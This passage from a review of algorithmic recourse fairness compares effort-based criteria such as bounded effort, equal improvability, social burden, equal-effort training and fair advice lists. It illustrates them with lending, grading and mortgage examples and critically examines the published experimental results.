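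bounded effort: E[ max reward(x, x′) subject to effort(x, x′) ≤ δ | A = a ]

threshold reward: E[ min effort(x, x′) subject to reward(x, x′) ≥ δ | A = a ]

effort-reward: E[ max ( reward(x, x′) − effort(x, x′) ) | A = a ]

Bounded effort compares how much people in each group could gain with a fixed amount of effort, and is based on evidence from behavioural economics that willpower is limited. Threshold reward compares how much effort they would need to reach a fixed reward. Heidari and colleagues follow Roemer in measuring effort by how far a person climbs in the ranking of their own group.

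The measures were applied to data on 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, using three models that predicted final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. Each student could change only by copying the features of another student in the data. This keeps the changes realistic, but makes the results depend on who is in the dataset.

The results depended heavily on the choice of δ. Under threshold reward, the same linear model was unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on how large a grade increase the students wanted. The ranking of the three models also changed with δ, under both threshold reward and bounded effort.

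Heidari and colleagues present the effort-reward measure as a solution because it has no δ. But subtracting effort from reward requires converting between percentile ranks and grade points, and a different conversion rate could change the ranking again.

The effort-reward measure revealed a difference between two linear models that their errors did not. The models had average errors of 2.03 and 2.05 grade points, and similar errors for each sex, but their effort-reward unfairness was 0.043 and 0.532. The first model used only features that students could change. The second also used features they could not change, such as parents' education, and gave study time only a quarter of the weight it had in the first, so the same extra study raised a student's predicted grade by much less. This does not explain why the difference between the sexes was so much larger under the second model.

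### Equal improvability

Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, apply a fixed budget to yes-or-no decisions. Their criterion requires the same share of rejected people in every group to be able to get accepted with effort of at most δ:

P( r(X) ≤ δ | Ŷ = 0, A = a ) is the same for every group a

This is the height of Kavouras and colleagues' curve at a single budget. Only changes that make a person better qualified count as effort. For example, a bank customer might improve their score by using a different means of communication, but this wouldn't count because it wouldn't make them more likely to repay.

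For comparison, Guldogan and colleagues translate bounded effort into the same terms:

P( r(X) ≤ δ and Ŷ = 0 | A = a ) is the same for every group a

The two formulas differ only in whether they divide by the number of rejected people or by the size of the whole group, but they can give opposite results. The lender in the earlier example rejects 10% of men and 40% of women. If half of the rejected people of each sex could get a loan within the budget, equal improvability holds, at 50% for both. Bounded effort fails, because 5% of all men and 20% of all women could do so. Women appear to have the advantage only because the lender rejects more of them. To satisfy bounded effort without changing its rejection rates or the men's prospects, the lender would have to ensure that only 12.5% of the women it rejects could get a loan within the budget.

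The bounded-effort share is the equal-improvability share multiplied by the rejection rate. Guldogan and colleagues use this to prove that a predictor that satisfies any two of equal improvability, bounded effort and equal acceptance rates also satisfies the third, provided that every group has some rejected people and some of them can improve enough to be accepted. A predictor with unequal acceptance rates can therefore satisfy at most one of the two effort criteria.

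### Budgets against averages

Equal improvability and equal average effort coincide in simple cases. Guldogan and colleagues prove that equal improvability implies equal average effort if the two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same variance and each group has its own cutoff. Equal improvability then requires the cutoffs to be equally far from their groups' means, so the shortfalls of rejected people have the same distribution in both groups.

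In general they can disagree, and the budget can determine which group seems worse off:

| Efforts of rejected people | Average | Accepted with budget 2 | With budget 4 | With budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men: 1, 1, 7 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Women: 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The averages are equal. A budget of 2 favours men, a budget of 4 favours women, and a budget of 8 shows no difference.

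Guldogan and colleagues let the budget depend on the task. In the German Credit data, they allowed a change of one skill level, so an unskilled worker could become skilled but not highly qualified. In data on Californians' incomes, they allowed a change of three levels of education. A real deadline could justify a particular budget, such as the changes an applicant could make before scholarship applications close. Without such a deadline, an auditor should report results for several budgets.

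The main advantage of a budget is that outliers have little influence. In a dataset of n people, adding one person who needs effort M can raise the gap in improvability by at most about 1/n, but can raise the gap in average effort by about M/n. To test this, Guldogan and colleagues added 5% of extreme outliers to one group in simulated data, trained a predictor for each criterion, and measured the gaps without the outliers:

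| Predictor trained for | Outliers in training data | Error rate | Gap in improvability | Gap in average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal improvability | No | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Equal improvability | Yes | 0.1% | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Equal average effort | No | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Equal average effort | Yes | 2.0% | 0.348 | 0.291 |

The outliers barely affected the predictor trained for equal improvability, but made the other predictor much less fair to everyone else. This resistance to outliers is a clear benefit if they are recording errors, but a drawback if they are real people. With a budget of 2, someone who needs 3 units of effort counts the same as someone who needs 300, so a lender could make acceptance far harder for people already beyond the budget without changing the equal improvability measure.

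### Equal burdens can be equally bad

A predictor can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Barrainkua and colleagues consider this unacceptable for access to essential goods and services. They think social burden should be as close to zero as possible for everyone, and propose looking at the group with the highest burden:

max over a of B(a)

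They call this perspective Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Here is how it compares with the gap for four possible predictors:

| Predictor | Burden, women | Burden, men | Gap | Highest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Levelled down | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Better for both | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Better for women only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

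The levelled-down predictor ranks best on the gap alone, and the one that helps both groups ranks worst. The last two predictors tie for best on the highest burden.

### A training method for reducing the burden

To lower social burden, Barrainkua and colleagues developed a training method called MISOB, short for "minimax social burden":

1. Train an ordinary predictor until it is reasonably accurate.
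2. Find recourse for each person it wrongly rejects, and record the cost as that person's burden, bᵢ. Everyone else has a burden of zero.
3. Give each person the weight wᵢ below, and retrain the predictor so that errors on people with higher weights count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

wᵢ = 1 + α × N × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

N is the number of people, and α controls how strongly burdens affect the training. With α = 0.3 and 1,000 people, someone who bears 1% of the total burden gets a weight of 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 4, while someone with no burden gets a weight of 1. If the total burden is zero, everyone gets a weight of 1.

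MISOB never uses the protected attribute, so a lender can apply it without collecting data on race or sex, and an auditor can later check any combination of groups. But because it ignores group membership, it does not directly minimise the highest group burden, despite its name. It concentrates on individuals with high burdens, and if most of them belong to the better-off group, that group could benefit most. Barrainkua and colleagues show improvements in experiments and leave what the procedure converges to for later research.

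### What happened in the Adult data

In their main experiment, Barrainkua and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict high incomes in the Adult census data. They trained it in three ways: normally, with MISOB (α = 0.3), and with a standard correction that changes some predictions afterwards to equalise true positive rates. They searched for recourse with three existing methods and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They measured effort as the distance between sets of features, which doesn't correspond to hours or dollars.

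These are the results for race with one of the search methods:

| Result | Ordinary training | Equalised true positive rates | MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Highest group burden | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| Gap in burden | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Lowest true positive rate | 27% | 37% | 59% |
| Highest population-wide cost | 38.3 | 39.7 | 30.8 |
| Gap in population-wide cost | 12.3 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

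(The formula printed for the experiment takes the lowest group burden, but the discussion makes clear that the highest is meant.)

MISOB reduced the highest burden by 38% without losing accuracy, but the gap between the highest and lowest burdens grew from 0.01 to 0.16. The lowest burden, which is the highest minus the gap, fell from 1.27 to 0.63. Every group was therefore better off, but the group with the lowest burden gained most. Barrainkua and colleagues conclude from such results that a small gap can hide poor outcomes for everyone.

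The increase in the gap is less certain than the fall in the burden. The starting gap of 0.01 is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Absolute gaps with such a small average could not vary that much. Gaps in opposite directions probably cancelled out, so a typical run may have started with a gap much larger than 0.01.

The burden also seems to have fallen because the predictor accepted more high earners, not because recourse became easier. Dividing the burden by the share of high earners the predictor wrongly rejected gives an average effort per wrongly rejected person of roughly 1.8 to 2.0 with ordinary training and 1.9 to 2.0 with MISOB. Social burden combines this share with the average effort, so it can fall substantially even if the people who are still rejected need just as much effort to be accepted.

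Barrainkua and colleagues defined groups by race, by sex and by both together, and tested each grouping with the three search methods. MISOB lowered the highest burden in all nine comparisons, while the gap grew in six and shrank in three. The highest burden also fell in all twelve comparisons on two credit datasets. That evidence is weaker, because the German Credit results varied greatly between runs, and the predictors for the other dataset were only 51% to 59% accurate on data split evenly between good and bad outcomes. Values of α above 0.5 could reduce accuracy on the Adult data.

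Equalising true positive rates produced what looks like an extreme case of levelling down. When sex was the protected attribute, the rate was 0.00 for both men and women, so the predictor recognised almost no high earners. With one search method, the highest burden rose from 4.73 to 24.46. However, the reported accuracy of 80% doesn't fit true positive rates of 0.00. About 76% of the people in the Adult data have low incomes, so a predictor that rejected everyone would be right only that often. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how this correction usually performs.

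### Why gaps still matter

Levelling down is a good reason not to judge a predictor by its gap alone, but the highest burden cannot replace the gap. A predictor with burdens of 3 for women and 0.5 for men has the same highest burden as one with 3 for both, though only the first treats the sexes differently. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to distinguish the two. Barrainkua and colleagues propose the highest burden as a complement to measures of difference.

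A growing gap can also harm a group whose burden has fallen. If a college has a fixed number of places, a change that makes admission slightly easier for women and much easier for men may leave fewer places for women. This problem does not arise for a licence that everyone who qualifies can get, and the objection to levelling down is strongest in such cases.

Reporting each group's burden, instead of only the gap or the maximum, lets readers see whether a smaller gap came from lowering one group's burden or raising the other's. It also shows which group has the larger burden, which an absolute difference leaves out.

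Cavus and Yardimci instead count only the excess effort of the historically disadvantaged group, and record zero if the other group needs more. This suits an audit concerned with harm to that group, and once the efforts are equal, levelling down further cannot improve the score. But random errors no longer cancel out. If two samples from a fair predictor give gaps of +1 and −1, the recorded values are 1 and 0, which average 0.5 even though the group faces no disadvantage.

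## Can a predictor be made to require equal effort?

Making a lender's predictions fairer might also equalise effort. If it doesn't, the lender can directly train the predictor for equal effort, or keep the predictor and change the advice it gives to rejected applicants.

### Standard fairness corrections

Cavus and Yardimci found that standard corrections did not reliably reduce gaps in effort in five datasets, four of them about credit. They used logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting as predictors and searched for recourse in three ways, which gave 3,357 individual results. For each rejected person, they measured the distance to the recommended features, the number of features that would change, and the margin by which the new features would clear the cutoff. Distance is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range.

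The type of predictor did not significantly affect the gaps between groups, although its effect on the gap in distance was close to significant (p = 0.058). The search method did significantly affect the gaps, both in distance (p = 0.014) and in margin (p = 0.004). What-If, which sets each person's target as the most similar person in the data who had a good outcome, put the largest extra burden on disadvantaged groups. MOC builds new combinations of features, and Cavus and Yardimci used the closest one. The gaps in distance under MOC were near zero.

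A search that takes its answers from real people can report a gap that the predictor does not create. Suppose a man and a woman each need to earn $200 more a month to get a loan. If the successful applicant most similar to the man earns $250 more than he does, and the one most similar to the woman earns $400 more than she does, What-If reports a gap of $150, although both need the same raise. MOC's results suggest that much of the disparity in this study came from the search rather than the predictors.

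The corrections had mixed effects. Reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more, raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Uniform resampling, which evens out how often each group appears in the training data, raised it to 0.0125. These increases are small. In the Adult data, which has 12 features, an increase of 0.0045 amounts to about 5% of one feature's range.

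Preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes people near the decision boundary, looked better. It lowered the average gap in the margin from 0.200 to 0.0925. But the corrections differed significantly only on distance (p = 0.0016), not on the margin (p = 0.58), and the p-value for distance overstates the evidence. Its test statistic is 15.29, but the maximum possible with four options and five datasets is 15, so the test must have treated several results from the same dataset as independent.

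Preferential resampling also overcorrected. In the Adult data, it raised women's acceptance rate from about a third of men's to roughly equal, but it also raised women's true positive rate from about 0.92 times men's to between 1.6 and 1.8 times. If the correction shifted the burden to men, the study's one-sided measure would show an improvement.

The German Credit results are the least reliable because the test data included only 14 rejected people from the disadvantaged group and 22 from the other.

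Cavus and Yardimci suspect that reweighting moves the boundary into regions where the data contain few people from the disadvantaged group. Another, simpler explanation is that a more lenient lender can raise the average effort of rejected people, just as a stricter one can lower it. Suppose a lender rejects three women who are $100, $500 and $600 short, and a correction in effect lowers their cutoff by $100. The first woman gets a loan, and the average shortfall among rejected women rises from $400 to $450, even though all three are better off.

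### Training for equal distance

Gupta and colleagues made equal effort part of the training itself. Their method looks for the predictor with the smallest prediction loss that also satisfies

| average distance of rejected, A = 0 − average distance of rejected, A = 1 | ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the user will tolerate. For a linear predictor, which accepts people when w·x + b is positive, the distance of a rejected person from the boundary is

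|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The equal-effort constraint depends on who is rejected, but training a predictor with the constraint changes who is rejected. Gupta and colleagues therefore train in rounds, each time using the people rejected by the previous predictor in the constraint. For support vector machines, a common type of classifier, the constraint has the same effect as adding one artificial point to the training data, built from the features of the rejected people. For predictors without a usable formula, the method fits a simple approximation around each person.

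The method can treat some features as harder to change than others, but it sets no limits on what people can change, because Gupta and colleagues wanted to compare groups, not advise individuals. The shortest path to the decision boundary may therefore include an impossible change, such as a decrease in age. The loss of accuracy can also be large, as it was in the simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues.

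### Equal effort in mortgage lending

Fang and colleagues add feature costs, causal effects and the lender's finances. They define two kinds of effort for a rejected applicant with features x:

feature-independent effort c(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the predictor accepts x + δ

causal effort r(x) = the smallest ‖ξ‖ for which the predictor accepts x + Pξ

In the first, δ lists changes to the features, each of which leaves the others alone. In the second, ξ lists only what the applicant does directly, and the matrix P adds the side effects that follow in a linear causal model. Both use the same cost function,

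‖δ‖ = √(Σ W_j δ_j²)

where W_j is the cost weight of feature j. Features that nobody can change get a weight of 100 million. Feature-independent effort parity holds if the average of c(x) is the same for rejected women and rejected men. Causal effort parity requires the same of r(x).

Training then minimises

prediction loss + λ × | average effort of women − average effort of men |

A larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Computing everyone's cheapest change at every step of training would take too long, but for logistic regression there is a formula:

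c(x) = (shortfall in score) / √(Σ w_j² / W_j)

where w_j is the weight that the predictor gives to feature j. Suppose the score is 3 × income + 4 × savings, both cost weights are 1, and an applicant is 10 points short. Her effort is 10/√(9 + 16) = 2, and the cheapest plan raises income by 1.2 and savings by 1.6. If each unit of income also adds half a unit of savings, income is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 points, and her causal effort is 10/√(25 + 16) = 1.56.

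During training, the method gives each person a weight that falls gradually as their predicted repayment probability rises, instead of counting only rejected people, so that the gap changes smoothly. An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.73. One with 0.6, whom the predictor accepts, still has a weight of 0.27 and counts as needing zero effort. Training therefore reduces an approximation of the gap among rejected people.

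Fang and colleagues linked US government records of mortgage applicants' sex and income to repayment records from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. Their sample has 9,195 loans from 2018, made to 3,794 women (6.9% of whom defaulted) and 5,401 men (6.8%). All of these people had received a mortgage, so the "rejected" applicants are those the model classifies as likely to default.

The table shows averages over five runs. AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted, so random guessing would score 0.5. The margin is a year's interest minus the expected loss per approved loan, calculated from the reported averages. RAROC, the risk-adjusted return on capital, divides such a margin by a measure of possible unexpected losses.

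| Goal of training | λ | Reduction in effort gap | AUC | Accuracy | Margin | RAROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0 | – | 0.724 | 71.9% | $2,721 | 0.115 |
| Feature-independent parity | 0.8 | 60% | 0.722 | 70.6% | $2,271 | 0.103 |
| Causal parity | 0.04 | 91% | 0.669 | 70.1% | $927 | 0.037 |
| Causal parity | 0.8 | 96% | 0.650 | 63.0% | $1,065 | 0.040 |
| Equal effort for twins | 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.723 | 71.5% | $2,697 | 0.115 |

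Feature-independent parity reduces the lender's margin by about a sixth. Causal parity reduces it by more than half and lowers RAROC by about two thirds. Fang and colleagues stress that RAROC stays positive, but few lenders would consider these reductions small. The expected losses are calculated from each predictor's own estimates of default, not from actual defaults, so part of the change may reflect different estimates rather than worse loans. Accuracy is a poor guide here because approving everyone would be correct 93% of the time.

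### Why the causal results need care

For a given logistic predictor, the two kinds of parity agree, so if one gap is zero, the other is too. As in the experiments by Raimondi and colleagues, causal effects change everyone's effort by the same factor (1.28 in the example above). The factor can vary if limits restrict the changes applicants can make, or if applicants differ in their causal effects or in how much effort a given change takes.

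The results therefore differ because of how training responds to the penalty. A predictor can shrink an absolute gap either by bringing the groups closer together or by lowering everyone's effort by the same proportion. If women need 4 units of effort and men need 2, cutting both by 90% also cuts the gap by 90%, but women still need twice as much.

Fang and colleagues' other measurements help distinguish these. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the share of each group below every level of effort and reports the largest difference. It stays the same if everyone's effort shrinks by the same factor. With λ = 0.04, causal training cut the effort gap by 91%, but this statistic fell only from 0.126 to 0.108, and a related one, Cramér–von Mises, rose from 0.314 to 0.375. Both vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that the two groups' efforts were still distributed almost as differently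 as before. With λ = 0.8, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic fell to 0.063, so stronger training brought the distributions closer.

The large losses that came with causal parity may also be specific to this predictor. When Fang and colleagues used a support vector machine, causal training reduced the gap by 60–70% while predictive performance and the financial measures stayed broadly stable.

In a linear causal model, one condition on the predictor's weights is enough to equalise effort between every person and their counterfactual twin (last row of the table), even though this sounds more demanding than equalising average effort. One condition is enough because every woman differs from her twin by the same amounts. For example, if being male adds 2 to income and 1 to debt, a score of income − 2 × debt is the same for both twins. But the model cannot represent a difference in spread, such as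 the one between the two groups of credit card applicants described earlier, so equal effort for twins may leave a gap between real groups.

### When equality holds under another cost function

The formula for logistic regression also shows when a predictor trained for equal effort stays fair under different cost weights. With the earlier score of 3 × income + 4 × savings, a woman and a man who are both 10 points short need 2 units of effort each. If saving becomes harder and its cost weight rises from 1 to 4, they each need 10/√(9 + 4) = 2.77 units. The new weights multiply everyone's effort by the same factor, so equal averages stay equal. The same is true of any cost function that depends only on the change and doubles when the change doubles.

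This fails in several common situations, such as when a limit affects only one group. If the woman cannot work longer hours and can only save more, she needs 10/4 = 2.5 units under the original weights, while the man still needs 2.

Equal effort is also hard to guarantee when the predictor's boundary is not a single straight line. When a lender set separate minimums for income and savings, Ana and Ben needed equal effort only if $100 of monthly income was as hard to get as $1,000 of savings. A predictor trained to be fair at that exchange rate is unfair at any other. Decision trees and neural networks often have boundaries with corners or bends, so people near different parts of the boundary need different kinds of change.

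Equality of effort can also fail if effort doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the change. Suppose two rejected men need changes of 1 and 3, and two rejected women each need a change of 2. The average change is 2 for both groups, but if effort is the square of the change, the men's average effort is 5 and the women's is 4.

An effort score may give an applicant little information. In the mortgage study, Fang and colleagues list five plans for someone with an income of $92,000 whom the model rejected. One plan requires $6,980 more income a year and another requires $99,320 more, yet the effort scores of all five lie between 0.1586 and 0.1602. Every plan also adds a co-borrower. That step alone would score more than 0.16 under each set of weights in the study, so the scores seem to leave it out.

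### Equal cost without equal access

A predictor can meet a constraint on the average cost of recourse by denying one group recourse altogether, because the average leaves out people without recourse. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill (2025) trained a simulated mortgage lender's predictor for accuracy and equal average cost. The cost gap fell to 0.011, but among applicants who deserved a loan, the predictor rejected 90% of the women and 70% of the men, and the rejected women were 24 percentage points less likely than the rejected men to have any recourse.

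Boxer and Neill instead give everyone a burden between 0 and 1. Accepted people have a burden of 0 and rejected people without recourse have a burden of 1. For the others, with recourse that costs c, it is

b = (e^(10c) − 1) / (e^(10c) + 1)

A cost of 0.05 gives a burden of 0.24, and a cost of 0.2 gives 0.76. People without recourse now count, and the auditor does not have to invent a maximum cost for them. But the factor of 10 is still a choice, and it determines how close the burden of a high-cost plan comes to that of having no plan.

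A person's excess burden is the amount by which their burden exceeds their twin's, or zero if the twin's is higher. Training jointly reduces prediction errors, burdens, excess burdens, and the difference between the groups' average excess burdens among people with the same true outcome.

These results are for a predictor of above-average first-year grades at law school, with race (Black or white) as the protected attribute. The error rate is the average of the error rates for students who got such grades and students who didn't, so guessing gives 50%.

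| Goal of training | Error rate | Rejected people with recourse | Gap in access to recourse | Gap in cost | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 77% | 51 points | 0.298 | 66 points |
| Accuracy and equal cost | 41.9% | 68% | 93 points | 0.343 | 66 points |
| Accuracy, equal cost and equal errors | 44.7% | 85% | 6 points | 0.051 | 8 points |
| Boxer and Neill's full objective | 45.0% | 100% | 0 points | 0.018 | 12 points |

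Training for equal cost widened the cost gap and left almost everyone in one group without recourse, while almost everyone in the other had it. In the first three rows, some runs had no cost gap because nobody in one group had recourse. Training on the full objective gave all rejected people recourse, but reduced the predictor's advantage over guessing from 8.6 to 5 points.

Each part of the objective had a different effect. When Boxer and Neill trained only for accuracy and low burdens, 98.5% of rejected people had recourse, but the gap in false positive rates stayed at 65 points. Balancing excess burdens alone cut that gap to 6 points but left 22% of rejected people without recourse.

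The results on the simulated mortgage data are less informative about how much accuracy is lost by making predictors fairer, because every method had an average error rate between 50.4% and 51.4%, no better than a coin toss. The method is also slow. It estimates the effect of each adjustment by slightly changing all the predictor's parameters at once, and Boxer and Neill trained each model for 12 hours, though the largest had only one layer of four hidden units.

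### Changing the advice

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, leave the predictor as it is and look for fairer recommendations. Their system produces a shared list of up to five actions, such as "raise your credit score by 40 points and your income by $5,000", from which each rejected person chooses the one that takes the smallest change. The list should meet two conditions:

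- Equal effectiveness: the same share of rejected people in each group can succeed with the list, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Equal choice: the groups have the same number of actions that work for at least 60% of their members.

Neither condition compares how much people have to change. A reinforcement learning algorithm builds the list by trial and error. Its reward rises with higher success rates and a greater variety of working actions, and falls with larger changes and larger differences between the groups.

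Ezzeddine and colleagues tested this with race as the protected attribute in the Adult data, and with gender in criminal justice and Alzheimer's data. They first trained each predictor to be reasonably fair, so that fair advice would not hide unfair decisions. When they set the system to aim for both conditions, the success rates for the two groups were 99% and 100% in the Adult data, 98% and 92% in the criminal justice data, and 85% and 86% in the Alzheimer's data. The groups always had the same number of actions to choose from.

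For comparison, Ezzeddine and colleagues also ran NiCE, the nearest-instance search that Cavus and Yardimci included in their study. The table compares average distances when the fair system makes separate lists for clusters of similar people:

| Data | Method | Success rates of the two groups | Distances of the two groups | Gap in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | NiCE | 100%, 100% | 0.211, 0.197 | 0.014 |
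| Adult | Fair lists | 97.9%, 99.1% | 0.081, 0.081 | 0.000 |
| Criminal justice | NiCE | 100%, 100% | 0.051, 0.101 | 0.050 |
| Criminal justice | Fair lists | 92.1%, 91.8% | 0.280, 0.264 | 0.016 |

In the Adult data, the fair lists required smaller changes from both groups. In the criminal justice data, they closed most of the gap by increasing the required change more than fivefold for one group and more than twofold for the other. Fewer people also succeeded. This is levelling down through advice, and it is hard to see who benefits, since the smaller changes that NiCE found would still work.

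Some of the changes are not actions people can take. The system treats a person's age at their latest arrest as changeable, but the only way to change it is to be arrested again. In the Alzheimer's data, the changeable features include the score on a test of mental functioning, which is a measure of the patient's condition, not an action.

### Predictor, advice or conditions?

Advice cannot reduce required effort. The predictor and the cost function determine the cheapest change that works, and a better search can only come closer to finding it. To see what this leaves for other remedies, take Ana again, who finds each extra $100 of monthly income twice as hard to earn as Ben does. Both need $400 more to get a loan, but the lender's software mistakenly tells Ana that she needs $500. With one unit of effort per $100 for Ben, the possible remedies give:

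| Situation | Ana's effort | Ben's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Present advice | 10 | 4 |
| Accurate advice | 8 | 4 |
| Accurate advice and childcare that halves Ana's costs | 4 | 4 |
| Accurate advice and a cutoff $200 lower for Ana | 4 | 4 |

Better advice reduces Ana's effort by 2 units without reducing the lender's accuracy, and it can be introduced quickly. It can close the remaining gap of 4 units only by telling Ben to earn $800 more, which is twice the increase he needs.

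Changing the predictor can close the gap, but a lower cutoff for Ana means the lender treats two people with the same income differently. Fang and colleagues' method avoids separate cutoffs by using the protected attribute only in training. They warn that even this is sensitive in regulated credit markets, and recommend that lenders start by using effort gaps for audits. Huang and colleagues propose relabelling the training data, and Barrainkua and colleagues give more weight to people with high burdens. Both approaches also change the predictor.

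For people with no recourse at all, changing the predictor is usually the only way to provide it. If a lender rejects everyone who has ever missed a payment, neither advice nor childcare will help someone who has missed one get a loan. The lender would have to rely less on missed payments, which may mean approving more people who default.

Cheaper childcare removes the cause of Ana's extra effort and helps her with every lender. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend this kind of societal intervention when changing the predictor would have too many drawbacks. But a lender can rarely provide it, and whoever pays for it needs to know which costs differ between groups, about which there is little data. It may also help less when only a limited number of applicants can be accepted, because the cutoff rises when many of them improve.
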